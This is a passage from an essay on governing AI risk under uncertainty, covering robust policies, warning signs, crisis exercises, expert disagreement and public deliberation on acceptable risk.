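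Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Someone has to choose that range, so the method can't do without probabilities altogether. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways added that the policies should also help if the risk is high. That is a different test, and it could favour the restrictions that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

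Experts' main task here is to estimate what each policy would achieve. The example assumed that testing cuts the risk by a fifth, and a wrong figure could change the choice. An overall p(doom) doesn't help, because it already includes a guess about what governments will do. Another reader of AI as Normal Technology explained this with asteroids. If people were sure to deflect any asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but that wouldn't mean nobody needs to deflect them. The reader thought AI forecasts couldn't be separated from policy in this way, because companies make their systems more controllable in order to sell them. That makes a policy's effect hard to estimate, but governments still need some idea of it before they spend money.

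A government can also start small and tighten its rules if warning signs appear. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends giving policymakers the means to act early, scale up their measures and respond quickly to changing conditions. Experts would then have to say which signs matter. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of such milestones are more useful than forecasts of extinction, if the milestones are well defined. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

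Some planning for AI already works this way. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a January 2026 meeting of lawmakers and experts on "no-regrets" steps and warning signs. Rich Girven reports that a team at RAND, an American research organisation, has run 52 sessions of crisis exercises about AGI to prepare officials for decisions, without trying to predict which crisis will come. Such exercises can reveal, for example, that nobody has the authority to switch off a dangerous system, but they can't show how much to spend on preventing one.

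### Who decides which risks are acceptable

Laypeople also have a claim to influence AI policy that doesn't depend on the accuracy of their forecasts. A surgeon may know that an operation has a 5% chance of causing paralysis, but the patient decides whether a life without pain is worth that risk. The patient's right to refuse doesn't make their estimate of the danger as good as the surgeon's. Similarly, two people could agree that an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a good chance of curing cancer, and still disagree about whether to build it. Someone with cancer may want to go ahead, while the parents of a healthy baby may not. Knowing how neural networks work gives a researcher no special authority to settle that disagreement.

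Expertise doesn't give anyone the authority to decide who should bear a risk. A company's shareholders would receive most of the profit from a dangerous system, while everyone would share the danger, including people in countries with no say over the company. Deciding how much economic growth to give up for safety, or how much weight to give people who aren't yet born, also depends on values. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) treats scientific evidence as one input into decisions that society makes according to its values.

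Experts' values also affect their advice. An adviser who fears a catastrophe more than a lost opportunity may describe the same evidence in more alarming terms. *On elephants and octopuses* describes a model of advice that treats this influence as unavoidable. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, a medical panel might have stressed health while a panel of social scientists stressed the harm of isolation, and policymakers would have chosen between those priorities. Moore and MacKenzie argue in *Policymaking During Crises* that open disagreement among diverse experts makes it harder for leaders to pass off a political judgment as expert advice. This is a reason to publish the full spread of experts' estimates about AI, along with their reasons, because a median hides the disagreement.

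Public deliberation, in which citizens hear evidence and discuss a choice before giving their view, can help with questions of value. People often haven't thought about what they would give up to make AI safer, and they may change their minds when they hear from someone who would lose a job or a treatment. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* describes democracy as this kind of mutual learning and contrasts it with experts working out the best policy from fixed preferences. Deliberation also partly meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that governments justify restrictions to the people who bear the burden.

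It is much less reliable for settling facts. Before the Harvard event on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the audience's average estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to differences in wording and more than two years of progress in AI. Choosing participants at random would remove the self-selection but wouldn't give them knowledge of AI. Even supplying that knowledge might not help, since giving forecasters more facts didn't measurably improve their accuracy in the study of social programmes.

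A group of citizens could instead say how high the risk would have to be before they accepted a given sacrifice. Suppose that, after a fair discussion, they would support a long pause in AI development if the chance of extinction by 2100 were above 5%, and oppose it otherwise. That would settle the question of values, but AI experts' estimates fall on both sides of 5%, so the government would still have to judge which experts to believe.
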